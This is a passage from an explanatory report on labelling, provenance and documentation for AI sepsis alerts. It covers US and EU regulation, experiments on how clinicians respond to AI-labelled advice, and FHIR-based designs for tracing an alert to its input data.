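The HTI-1 rule required certified systems to support "source attributes", standard facts about each decision-support tool. The requirement is part of the criterion in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025). For tools that make predictions, Mondaq's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation* counts 31 attributes in nine categories, effective 1 January 2025. They cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, uses outside its scope, the data behind it, its validation and measured performance, and maintenance plans. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that users must be able to reach a plain-language version through direct display, drill-down or a link. The information could therefore be several clicks away from the alert.

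According to ONC's guide to the criterion, the duty fell on developers of certified systems and covered any predictive tool they supplied as part of the certified product. Certified systems also had to let selected users edit the attributes and create new ones, so a hospital could have added the PPV measured on its own wards. Developers also had to carry out risk management for their predictive tools.

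Source attributes document the model, so they could show that developers had tested it only on emergency patients, which matters to a hospital about to switch it on for surgical wards. They would not show that a particular alert used an out-of-date temperature reading. They also applied to products that FDA had not reviewed. Epic, for example, released both of its sepsis models before FDA had authorised any AI software for sepsis.

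#### The HTI-5 dispute

ONC published the proposed rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), known as HTI-5, on 29 December 2025. It would remove 34 of the 60 criteria in ONC's certification programme and revise seven. One revision would end the requirements for source attributes, which ONC called AI "model cards".

The HTI-5 proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. ONC's reasons for the final decision, according to *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) on the health care AI blog Nonalgorithmic, were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination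 rule. The National Law Review adds that ONC relied on developers' reports about how often clinicians opened the cards, and that developers also bore the cost of the requirement.

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some argued that the real readers of model cards are the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. In a letter to ONC, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared source attributes to a nutrition label. The Legal 500 reports that other commenters objected to the wider programme of cuts, warning that hospitals would have to verify what products could do and negotiate for features that certification used to guarantee.

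Low use of model cards at the bedside is unsurprising, because a nurse responding to an alert has little need for a description of the training data. That description could still be useful to a committee choosing software, and counting how often clinicians open the cards does not show whether it is.

ONC's argument that safety is FDA's responsibility is stronger for products that FDA has reviewed. Users of a cleared sepsis device still get much of the same documentation under the special controls. For software that FDA has not reviewed, hospitals lose the main federal guarantee of receiving that documentation. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools fall outside FDA's device review, which leaves only the nondiscrimination rule. That rule requires hospitals to look for discriminatory effects in the tools they use, but it does not require an alert to show staff anything.

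ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published on 28 October 2026, makes the removal final. From 28 December 2026, it ends the source attributes for both predictive and rule-based tools, and the risk-management duty for predictive ones. The rule is otherwise narrower than the proposal, removing 14 certification criteria instead of 34, revising seven and leaving 39 unchanged. HHS estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion.

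Developers may keep supplying model cards, and The National Law Review advises them to check what their contracts with customers still require. Hospitals can write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements, as Nonalgorithmic suggests. A large health system may have the bargaining power and staff to do this, but a small hospital may not.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. An AI product is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an independent body to assess it. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs such an assessment, so an AI sepsis alert sold as a medical device will normally be high-risk. Annex III of the Act also lists specific uses as high-risk, including the triage of patients in emergency health care.

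A fixed-rule alert may fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The Qatari alert would probably be exempt for that reason, while a machine-learning model would not.

Article 13 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the organisation using it, here the hospital, can interpret its output. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks, required input data and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. Where applicable, they must also describe any technical features that help to explain the output. Article 13 does not require a list of contributing factors with every alert.

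**Article 14** requires a design that enables the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. FDA cites the same bias to argue that staff in an emergency cannot review an alert properly, whereas the EU expects design and training to help staff resist it. Awareness alone is of limited use to the nurse on the surgical ward, who may know that people over-trust alerts and still have no way of telling that this one used an old temperature.

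**Article 26** requires the hospital to follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system works. If the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If it controls the system's automatic logs, it must keep them for at least six months. These logs could help investigators reconstruct an alert, but the hospital does not have to show them to the nurse.

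Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before the workers become subject to a high-risk system at work. It is unclear whether this covers a nurse who only receives alerts, and the duty is to give advance notice, not to put an AI label on each message. The article also requires hospitals to tell patients when a system that falls under Annex III, such as triage software, makes or helps make decisions about them.

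**Article 50** contains the Act's general transparency duties, which apply to some systems that are not high-risk. Developers must ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It is doubtful whether reading a one-way alert counts as interaction. Developers of systems that generate text must also mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form, with exceptions such as help with standard editing. This duty could cover an alert written by a language model, but it does not fit a bare risk score well. A nurse might never see the mark, because it is meant for software.

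Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers uses listed in Annex III, so a patient whom triage software ranked too low could invoke it. A patient who was the subject of a sepsis alert could not if the software is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Any explanation goes to the patient after the decision, too late to help staff verify the alert.

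Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements:

| Type of software | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage software under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Sepsis alert that is high-risk as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A product that both warns of sepsis and ranks patients in an emergency department might belong in both rows, and its developer would be wise to plan for the earlier date. Products already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. Staff may therefore work for years after 2028 with older alerts that don't have to meet Articles 13 and 14. The postponement does not affect the EU's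 medical device law, which already requires instructions that state a device's purpose and performance.

### US state disclosure laws

California's AB 3030, in force since 1 January 2025, applies when a health facility, clinic or doctor's practice uses generative AI (AI that produces content such as text) to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. The message must disclose that generative AI produced it and explain how to reach a human. The law does not require the disclosure if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

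AB 3030 does not apply to a sepsis alert on a nurse's screen, because the alert is not a communication to a patient. Most sepsis models also calculate a score rather than generate text, but even an alert written by a language model would be outside the law as long as only staff saw it.

Two Texas laws cover a broader range of technology, but they too require disclosure to patients rather than staff. HB 149, in force since 1 January 2026, requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in a health service or treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible afterwards in an emergency. SB 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to disclose this to patients and to review the records the AI creates. A Texas hospital may therefore have to tell the man on the surgical ward about the software even if the alert his nurse receives has no AI label.

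### The requirements compared

The table shows which of the four disclosures each of these rules requires. "No" means the rule does not specifically require the disclosure for each alert or tool, although a hospital or vendor may provide it voluntarily.

| Rule | AI label | Provenance | Explanation | Model documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance for exempt software, which excludes sepsis alerts | No | Recommended in part: the inputs, and any missing or unexpected values | Recommended in part: how the logic applied to this patient | Recommended |
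| US special controls for sepsis software, 21 CFR 880.6316 | No | No: only a general description of inputs | No | Yes |
| HTI-1 source attributes, until 28 December 2026 | No | No | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, sepsis alert as a medical device, from 2 August 2028 | No | Logs, but not on the alert | Only a description of any explanatory features | Yes |
| EU AI Act, emergency triage software, from 2 December 2027 | Notice to patients | Logs, but not on the alert | As above, plus a patient's right to an explanation afterwards | Yes |
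| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Possibly a machine-readable mark on generated text | No | No | No |
| California AB 3030 | For patients only, on messages from generative AI | No | No | No |
| Texas HB 149 and SB 1188 | For patients only | No | No | No |

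## Labelling an alert as AI-generated

None of the US or EU rules clearly requires an AI label on a sepsis alert that only staff will see, so vendors and hospitals can decide whether to add one. If they do, they also have to decide how to word it and whether the label should stay with the alert after a nurse passes it on.

### What the label covers

Sepsis Watch, Duke University's sepsis system, uses both fixed rules and a learned model, and shows each emergency patient on a coloured card. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a black card for patients who already meet the hospital's sepsis criteria and a red card for those the model estimates are at high risk of meeting them within four hours. A nurse can check a black card by comparing the patient's values with the criteria, but cannot redo the calculation behind a red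 one. Labelling the cards "Meets sepsis criteria" and "Model predicts sepsis within four hours" would make this difference clear to staff, whereas labelling both "AI-generated" would hide it.

Some tools, such as the community hospital's six-variable formula, are hard to classify as AI or non-AI. For a nurse, being able to repeat the calculation from the values in front of her matters more than the classification.

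A label can also identify the model and its limits. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, similar to the information supplied with a drug. The example sheet, for a sepsis model, lists the model's name, location and version, how it calculates risk, its measured accuracy and its intended use. The sheet also includes warnings against using the model in untested settings, after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. A hospital that adopts the model would need a new sheet with local figures.

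A full page is too long for an alert, but a line or two from it would fit. The table shows possible wordings for the alert about the man on the surgical ward.

| Wording | What the nurse learns | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | Software raised the concern, not a colleague | The same words appear on true and false alerts |
| "Sepsis model, version 3.2" | Which product to name if she reports an error | It means little to someone who does not know the model |
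| "Sepsis model, version 3.2; built for emergency patients" | A reason for extra doubt about a surgical patient | She has to guess how much doubt |
| "About 1 in 8 of these flags is sepsis; not validated after recent surgery" | A starting estimate and a specific limit | The low figure may tempt her to dismiss the alert, and "recent" is vague |

A label that describes a limit vaguely can mislead staff. The untested period for TREWS is only the first 90 minutes after surgery, so a warning about "recent surgery" on a TREWS alert would make the man's nurse doubt the alert for a reason that no longer applies to him.

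### Notes, phone calls and handovers

Staff who hear about an alert from a colleague don't see its on-screen label. In the Sepsis Watch programme, rapid response nurses monitor emergency patients remotely, review the records of those at high risk and phone the doctor in charge. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that she says she is calling from Sepsis Watch, gives the patient's risk level and then mentions something from the chart to show that she has reviewed it. This tells the doctor which part came from the software and which from the nurse. Sendak and colleagues raise the same problem for text messages, whose recipients may not realise that a model was involved.

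Written notes last longer than a phone call. Suppose a surgical nurse writes "high risk of sepsis" in the notes at 15:10 without saying that it came from an AI alert, and the evening nurse repeats it at handover. By midnight, a doctor who has never met the patient may mistake the phrase for the surgeon's opinion.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes a related problem with AI-written notes. Researchers added synthetic AI content to older patient records and asked language models to summarise them. The summaries included tentative diagnoses that the records did not support, and standard quality measures did not detect this. The test used language models as readers, so it doesn't show how often a nurse or doctor would make the same mistake.

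Professionals disagree about labelling such records. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, on colorectal surgery, recommends that clinical records state the role and extent of any AI involvement. *Response to Sun and Colleagues* argues that patients don't need to be notified once a clinician has edited an AI draft. Both are mainly about AI-drafted documents, but the second argument partly applies to alerts too, because once the nurse has examined the man, the findings are hers and it would be wrong to label them as AI-generated.

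The note can record the AI alert separately from what staff found: "15:00, sepsis model flagged high risk. 15:10, examined: temperature 38.6, newly confused, doctor called." A later reader can see that the software gave the first warning and that a person found the confusion. Software that reads the notes would also need a machine-readable tag, or it might count the alert as new evidence of sepsis.

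### Arguments for and against

The best argument for naming the system is that staff can learn its particular faults. An emergency doctor told Sandhu and colleagues that whenever the doctor ordered blood cultures, Sepsis Watch would prompt a call an hour later. The doctor had learned from experience that the alert was circular, triggered by the doctor's own order, which would have been harder to notice if the calls hadn't named the system.

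Naming the tool also helps staff report errors to the right team. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, Duke let users send written feedback through the Sepsis Watch application itself. A nurse on a ward with several prediction tools needs to know which one produced the alert, and the team that maintains it needs the version, but the label "AI-generated" includes neither.

One argument against labelling alerts as AI-generated is that an alert's origin is poor evidence of whether it is true. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* notes that knowing whether a human or an AI wrote online health content does not prove whether it is accurate. Fixed rules can also be wrong more often than learned models. NEWS2, a rule-based score that would carry no AI label, had a lower positive predictive value in ambulance patients than TREWS, a learned model, had in hospital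 patients. The groups differ, so this does not rank the tools, but labelling only TREWS would direct staff's suspicion at an alert's origin rather than its accuracy.

Staff may also stop noticing the label "AI-generated" if it appears on every alert in a unit, since it then distinguishes none of them. Nurses who are tired of alerts may be especially likely to skip it. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital, and alert fatigue had the strongest association with their stated intention to override AI alerts. The survey recorded intentions at a single time, so it cannot show that fatigue caused them.

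The most serious objection to labelling is that it could make staff distrust an alert and delay treatment. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey of 57 acute-care clinicians, 75% trusted AI for stable ward patients, but only 47% did for deteriorating patients and 44% for the critically ill. A label might therefore raise the most doubt about alerts for the patients for whom delay is most dangerous. However, people do not always act on the attitudes they report in surveys.

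### Experiments that vary the stated source

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether physicians treat the same advice differently when they believe AI produced it. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to review eight chest X-rays online. Each case came with a short history and a suggested diagnosis, which was correct in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts prepared all the advice, but the researchers attributed it to "CHEST-AI" in one half of the comparison and to an experienced radiologist, Dr S. Johnson, in the other.

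Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from AI. The other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. The stated source did not significantly affect diagnostic accuracy in either group, so the radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice did not help them avoid its errors.

Whether the advice was correct mattered far more. Radiologists performed about 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians performed about 38% better. About 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians accepted both wrong diagnoses.

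The result suggests that a bare label may have little effect, but the experiment did not quite test one. Every participant received one of two descriptions that included a claim of a performance record "on par with experts in the field". A plain "AI-generated" label, with no claim of accuracy, might have a different effect. The setting also differed from a ward. The physicians had the X-ray in front of them, faced no real patient and received wrong advice a quarter of the time, whereas most sepsis alerts are false. The researchers measured opinions and diagnoses but not delay, so the study does not resolve the main safety objection.

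Gaube, Suresh and colleagues got different results in their follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), which analysed 222 physicians who received only correct advice. When the X-ray had no markings to support the advice, the AI label roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis (odds ratio 2.10, 95% confidence interval 1.22 to 3.59). The average gains were small, at 3% for radiologists and 4% for the other physicians, and neither was significant on its own. Unlike in the earlier study, radiologists did not rate AI advice lower.

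Because all the advice was correct, anyone who accepted more of it scored higher. The AI label may have made physicians more willing to agree, which would do harm when an alert is false. Together, the two experiments suggest that hospitals cannot rely on an AI label to make doctors more sceptical.

A more recent experiment shows that this scepticism can be weak. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) told 105 physicians that an AI system had classified 60 fictitious patients as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. In fact, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each outcome immediately, but the classification still influenced whom they treated. In a second experiment, physicians failed to notice that the drug had no effect on any patient.

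Every physician knew that the classification came from AI, so the study cannot isolate the effect of labelling it as AI-generated. It does show that knowing this alone was not enough to make them question the classification. Ward staff are in a harder position because they may never learn whether an alert was right.

Outside urgent care, people often rate work lower when they know or suspect that AI produced it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI-written advice from expert advice, but 94% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written. However, they may have attributed advice to an expert because they preferred it. *Human or machine?* varied the labels on translated texts. An AI label lowered quality scores and led participants to make 17.8% more revisions, regardless of the text's actual source. Closer checking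 would be welcome from nurses who have time for it, but the extra revisions don't necessarily mean that participants found more errors.

Labels also need to be accurate. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports that correct source labels had modest benefits, while incorrect ones made people worse at judging which advice to trust. A hospital that labels a fixed-rule alert as "AI" could similarly make staff worse at judging whether to trust it.

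### Evidence for informative labels

A label with an error rate gives staff more information than the word "AI" alone, and experiments offer some support for using one. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Both groups assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light, both based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

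Physicians in both groups presumably knew they were consulting ChatGPT, so the gain came from something beyond an AI label. The researchers did not test the two additions separately. The traffic light changed from case to case, while a line such as "about 1 in 8 of these flags is sepsis" is the same on every alert. The trial is therefore better evidence for case-specific warnings than for a fixed accuracy figure.

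Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested the effect of stating a fixed accuracy figure. They asked 175 university students to classify tissue samples for an invented disease with help from a simulated AI system that was wrong in 10 of 60 cases. Before starting, one group read that 20% of the system's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy.

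| Information given | Errors on the 10 samples where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% |
| "80% correct" | 20% |
| None | 29% |

Only the "20% wrong" and no-information groups differed significantly, and only in the second half of the assisted task. The two ways of stating the accuracy did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports giving staff a figure more than it supports a particular phrasing. The warning did not appear to make students reject correct recommendations. In a later experiment, students with AI help and a general warning still made more errors than students who worked without AI.

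According to *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, earlier studies of telling users how accurate an algorithm was had mixed results. A high accuracy figure can also reassure users too much. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, one doctor said that hearing of the tool's high sensitivity gave "mental reassurance" when it reported an X-ray as normal.

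A label on sepsis alerts could make staff trust them too little. The students' AI system was right five times in six, so a warning corrected excessive trust. But a nurse who reads that seven in eight sepsis flags are false may conclude that she can ignore them.

The figures from FDA's summary of the TREWS test show why that would be a mistake. About 19% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 0.7% (48 of 6,763) of patients who had neither a correct alert nor a false one, so a flagged patient was about 27 times as likely to have sepsis. A label that reads "About 1 in 5 flagged patients has sepsis, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 others" discloses false alerts just as honestly, and it gives the nurse a reason to examine the patient. None of these experiments tested such a comparison, so a hospital should try it with its own nurses, using its own figures, and measure how quickly the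 nurses respond to true alerts as well as how many false ones they catch.

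## Tracing an alert to the data behind it

Even a label that states the local error rate is the same on every alert, so it cannot show a nurse that a particular alert depends on a mistyped pulse. She needs the alert's provenance to find that out. Standards for recording provenance exist, but they leave most of the useful details optional, and a complete record for a large sepsis model is too long to read at the bedside.

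### Entities, activities and agents

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the general standard for provenance. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) builds it from three concepts. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a set of measurements. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent, which may be a person, an organisation or running software, bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

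For the man on the surgical ward, the activity is the calculation at 15:00. It used several entities, including the pulse of 118, the lactate of 2.6 and the temperature of 38.4, and produced a new one, the score of 0.71. The agent is version 3.2 of the model. Each input has its own history. The lactate, for example, came from an earlier activity, a laboratory test on blood that a nurse drew at 12:50. A reader can follow these links back from the alert to the measurements and samples taken at the bedside.

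A process can use an entity without its output being derived from that entity. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, sepsis software may read a temperature that doesn't affect the score. Ranking the inputs by their effect takes a separate calculation.

### The FHIR Provenance resource

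FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is the common standard for exchanging health records. The standards organisation Health Level Seven (HL7) publishes it. FHIR divides a record into units called resources, so that a pulse reading is one resource and an order for blood cultures is another. HL7's *Resource Provenance* defines a further resource for provenance, based on the W3C concepts. These are its main fields, filled in for the 15:00 alert:

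| Field | Contents | Required |
|---|---|---|
| target | The risk score or alert that the software produced | Yes |
| agent | The sepsis model, version 3.2 | Yes |
| occurred | 15:00, when the software calculated the score | No |
| recorded | When the system saved this provenance record | No |
| entity | References to the pulse, lactate, temperature and other inputs | No |

A record that identified only the alert and the software would meet HL7's FHIR standard, but it would give the nurse no values or times. Earlier releases required a time in the "recorded" field, but HL7 has since made that field optional. A hospital that asks a vendor for "FHIR provenance" without listing the fields it wants may get very little information.

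FHIR has a separate resource, AuditEvent, for logging events such as a program reading a patient's data. The program that creates an alert also prepares its Provenance, while the system that supplies the data often writes the AuditEvent, so the hospital can compare records from two systems. If the vendor's Provenance lists a lactate result that the hospital's log does not show its record system supplying, someone should investigate.

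A Provenance resource links to the alert it describes, but the alert may not link back, so software that displays the alert has to find its provenance. *AI use transparency in healthcare* (2025), a post on a blog about health data security, lists three ways to do this. The software can search for provenance when it finds an AI label, it can request provenance along with its original search results, or the developer can store the provenance inside the resource it describes. The last option would help when patients move between hospitals, because the new hospital may not have access to the old one's server.

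### The HL7 code for AI-derived data

HL7 also has a code, AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"), that software can attach to any resource. Another program could check for this code to avoid counting an old alert as new evidence of sepsis. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* guide gives rules for using the code, but the current working version changes regularly and HL7 has not yet authorised it for publication. According to *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot* (2025), on the same blog, the guide should let people and other systems see which data came from AI, and when, how and by which algorithm the data were produced.

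The working version requires the code on every resource that AI has influenced, but leaves Provenance optional. An earlier HL7 draft only recommended the code, on the grounds that labels might have adverse effects in some uses. Because the code is now mandatory, a program can check for AI involvement in one step, but missing Provenance does not show that no AI was involved.

This order of priority suits software better than nurses. A program that summarises records can use the code to set AI-generated entries aside. But the code does not show how much AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result, and it does not help a nurse check the pulse reading behind an alert. The guide allows a hospital to require Provenance through its own policy, which would be sensible for sepsis alerts.

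When a system does record Provenance, the guide has places for the software's name, version and manufacturer, the patient data it received, the people who reviewed its output, and a link to the model documentation. One record could therefore connect three of the four disclosures, all but the explanation.

The code has limits even as a label. HL7 defines an AI algorithm as any computer logic that might affect confidence in the data downstream, which seems to include the Qatari fixed-rule alert. The EU's AI Act would probably exclude that alert, so an alert could be labelled "AI" in the record without counting as AI in law. The label also relies on the system that produces the alert to declare its use of AI, and the guide provides no way to detect AI that a vendor hasn't declared.

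The guide also does not yet support HL7 version 2, an older message format. COMPOSER, the San Diego model, fetches patient data through FHIR, but Boussina and colleagues report that it writes its score and main factors back to the record in HL7 version 2. A hospital with a similar set-up would need another way to attach the code and the provenance.

### The source field in CDS Hooks

HL7's *CDS Hooks* is a standard for showing advice to clinicians as they work, for example when a doctor opens a patient's chart. The record system calls an outside program, which returns a short message called a card. Every card has a "source" field, where a nurse could reasonably expect to find the patient's data.

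The "source" field has a different purpose, which the documentation of HAPI FHIR, a software library for FHIR, now defines as identifying the primary source of guidance. In *docs*, robs16 (2017), a contributor to the standard, had pointed out that "source" could mean the program that sent the card, the guidance behind its advice, or the research that supports it. HL7's *CRDHooksResponse*, a template for one use of these cards, requires the field to have a short label and allows a link and an icon.

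For the man's alert, the label might be "Sepsis model, version 3.2" and the link might lead to the model documentation. Both are useful, but a vendor could fill in the source field correctly without showing any patient data, so the values and their times would have to go in the card's main text.

### The fields a sepsis alert needs

The general standards do not specify which details to record, so a hospital has to decide what each sepsis alert should include. The table lists the fields that would expose the data errors described earlier.

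| Field | Error it exposes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value and unit | Typing errors and mixed-up units | A creatinine of 88 is normal in µmol/L but impossible in mg/dL |
| Time measured | Stale values | The temperature from 09:10 in a 15:00 alert |
| Time charted | Late entries that look like new events | A reading from 08:00 that enters the record at 10:00 |
| Device or person that entered it | Copying errors and faulty equipment | A pulse typed by hand, or one from a loose finger probe |
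| Missing or filled-in values | Assumptions that look like measurements | "Room air" for a patient whose oxygen nobody has charted |
| Time of scoring | Alerts that are out of date when someone reads them | A 15:00 alert that a nurse opens at 16:10 |
| Model version | Faults that begin with a software update | A surge in alerts on the day version 3.3 starts |
| Threshold | Alerts caused by a changed setting, and scores only just high enough | A score of 0.61 when the threshold is 0.60 |
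| Previous score | Jumps caused by a single new entry | A rise from 0.40 to 0.70 after one blood pressure |

If the model uses orders and drugs as inputs, the record should also show who ordered each one and when, so that staff can recognise an alert that only reflects what clinicians already suspected.

The time of scoring matters most when software runs on a schedule. COMPOSER collects data every hour, and its alert appears only when a nurse opens the patient's chart. By then the score may be old, and there may be newer results that the model has not used.

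Software can catch some of these errors without help from staff. COMPOSER's check for unfamiliar data may catch a typing error. Its developers also track the median of every input, which should reveal when a laboratory starts reporting in different units. But one mistyped pulse would hardly move the median, and the check for unfamiliar data could also miss it if the value is plausible, such as 118 entered in place of 88.

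### A worked example

In another invented case, a 66-year-old woman came in through the emergency department yesterday and is now on a medical ward. At 10:00 today, version 3.2 of the sepsis model gives her a score of 0.64, up from 0.42 an hour earlier. The threshold is 0.60, so her nurse receives an alert. The table shows five of the model's inputs.

| Input | Value used | Measured | Entered in the record | Origin | What the nurse can learn |
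|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 92/54 mmHg | 07:45 | 09:40 | Typed by an assistant | The reading is over two hours old, and the software received it late |
| White-cell count | 13.8 × 10⁹/L | Blood drawn 10:20 yesterday | 11:30 yesterday | Laboratory analyser | The count was raised yesterday, and today's is unknown |
| Creatinine | 0.9 mg/dL | Never | Never | Filled in by the software with a typical value | Nobody has measured how well her kidneys are working |
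| Pulse | 104 per minute | 09:50 | 09:50 | Bedside monitor | This value is recent |
| Change in upper blood pressure | Down 34 mmHg | From 23:10 to 07:45 | Never | Calculated by the software | It depends on the 07:45 reading, so it is not a separate warning sign |

Her pressure was already low at 07:45, but the software had no record of it when it calculated the 09:00 score. Without the times, the rise from 0.42 to 0.64 would look like a deterioration in the past hour. Her pressure may have recovered since 07:45, or it may have been low for more than two hours, and the nurse can take a new reading to find out.

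The late entry may also have delayed the alert. If the assistant had entered the reading at 07:45, the software might have sent a warning at 08:00. A hospital investigating a slow response would need both times to see that the delay came from charting rather than the model.

The filled-in creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL could make the score too low. That value is normal, but creatinine rises when the kidneys fail, as they can in sepsis. The laboratory had rejected yesterday's sample, so the patient's true level could be much higher. A nurse who sees that the value was assumed has a reason to take the alert more seriously, even though the old blood pressure reading is a reason to doubt it.

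### Inputs that change or that nobody charted

Suppose that at 10:25 the assistant notices that he misread the monitor and corrects the blood pressure from 92/54 to 122/74. If the alert links to the current value in the record, a nurse who opens it at 10:30 will see a normal blood pressure beside a sepsis warning. Someone reviewing the case months later might conclude that the model malfunctioned. The provenance has to keep the 92/54 that the model used and show the correction next to it: "Used 92/54; corrected to 122/74 at 10:25".

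Moreau and Missier note that it is hard to express the provenance of changing things precisely, and give the example of a daily weather report, whose underlying data change from day to day. Their model treats a corrected item as a new entity derived from the old one. Similarly, FHIR requires a reference to a resource to include its version where the version matters. But HL7 does not require every system to keep versions. If a hospital's record system overwrites old values, the alert software has to store its own copy of the data it used.

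A correction also changes any input that the software calculated from the wrong value. With a corrected reading of 122, the woman's upper blood pressure fell by 4 mmHg overnight, not 34. The next score needs its own provenance record, and the old record should stay unchanged.

Calculated inputs are awkward to trace because no one charted them. The fall of 34 mmHg is the difference between two readings, so the record has to list both readings and the method of calculation. If a model learns from how often staff take a patient's pulse, the input is a count, and the record has to list the times they took it. Symptoms that a language model extracts from typed notes need a link to the passage they came from.

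A program may fill in a missing value by carrying the last result forward, using an average from other patients, or assuming that the missing entry means "normal". The record should show that each filled-in value is an assumption and which method produced it.

### The cost of recording and the cost of reading

Sepsis ImmunoScore uses up to 22 inputs, according to FDA, and makes a single prediction for a patient whose doctor has ordered a blood culture. TREWS uses 115 inputs and makes a new prediction within an hour of new data arriving, according to Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026), a copy of FDA's summary. A provenance system for TREWS would have to record about five times as many inputs, repeatedly during a patient's stay.

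Computers can handle this volume. In a hospital with 500 patients, a model that scores each patient every hour from 115 inputs would produce 1.38 million input references a day. At 1,000 bytes each, a generous allowance for a reference and a few timestamps, they would take up about 1.4 gigabytes a day or 500 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Many inputs, such as past illnesses, rarely change from one hour to the next, so storing only the changes would take even less space.

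Storage is cheap enough for a hospital to keep provenance for low scores as well as those that set off an alert, at least for a limited time. Keeping it only for alerts would save more space, since COMPOSER produced an average of 235 alerts a month in its two emergency departments, far fewer than its hourly scores. But the hospital would then have no record to examine when the model missed a patient with sepsis, and could not tell whether a late entry, a filled-in value or the model itself had caused the low score.

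Engineering work is likely to cost more than storage. HL7 warns that provenance requirements may force other systems to add version numbers and unique identifiers. In an earlier draft, HL7 also cautioned that recording an AI system's whole process, including automatic safeguards and calls to other programs, produces very verbose records and may not be justified after the first period of use. This is less of a concern for a model that takes in a list of values and returns a score, because there is little to record beyond the inputs and the version. Provenance that contains patient data needs the same protection as the rest of the record.

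Reading all the inputs behind an alert can take a long time. Suppose each input comes with six facts: value, unit, time measured, time charted, origin and whether the software filled in the value. TREWS would then have 690 facts to read. At two seconds each, that would take a nurse 23 minutes, more than a third of the hour in which a patient with probable sepsis should receive antimicrobial drugs. Even the 22 inputs of Sepsis ImmunoScore would take more than four minutes.

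The hospital pays for most of the engineering once, but staff spend time reading the information shown with every alert, including the false ones. It therefore makes sense to record everything behind an alert but show very little of it at first.

### A layered display

A layered display puts a few decisive values on the alert itself, each with its time, and keeps the complete record one click away. For the woman on the medical ward, it might look like this:

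| Layer | When the nurse sees it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | At once | "Sepsis risk high (0.64). BP 92/54 at 07:45, charted 09:40. White cells from yesterday. Creatinine not measured." |
| Decisive values | At once, below the summary | Blood pressure 92/54 at 07:45 (126/78 at 23:10); pulse 104 at 09:50; previous score 0.42 at 09:00; threshold 0.60 |
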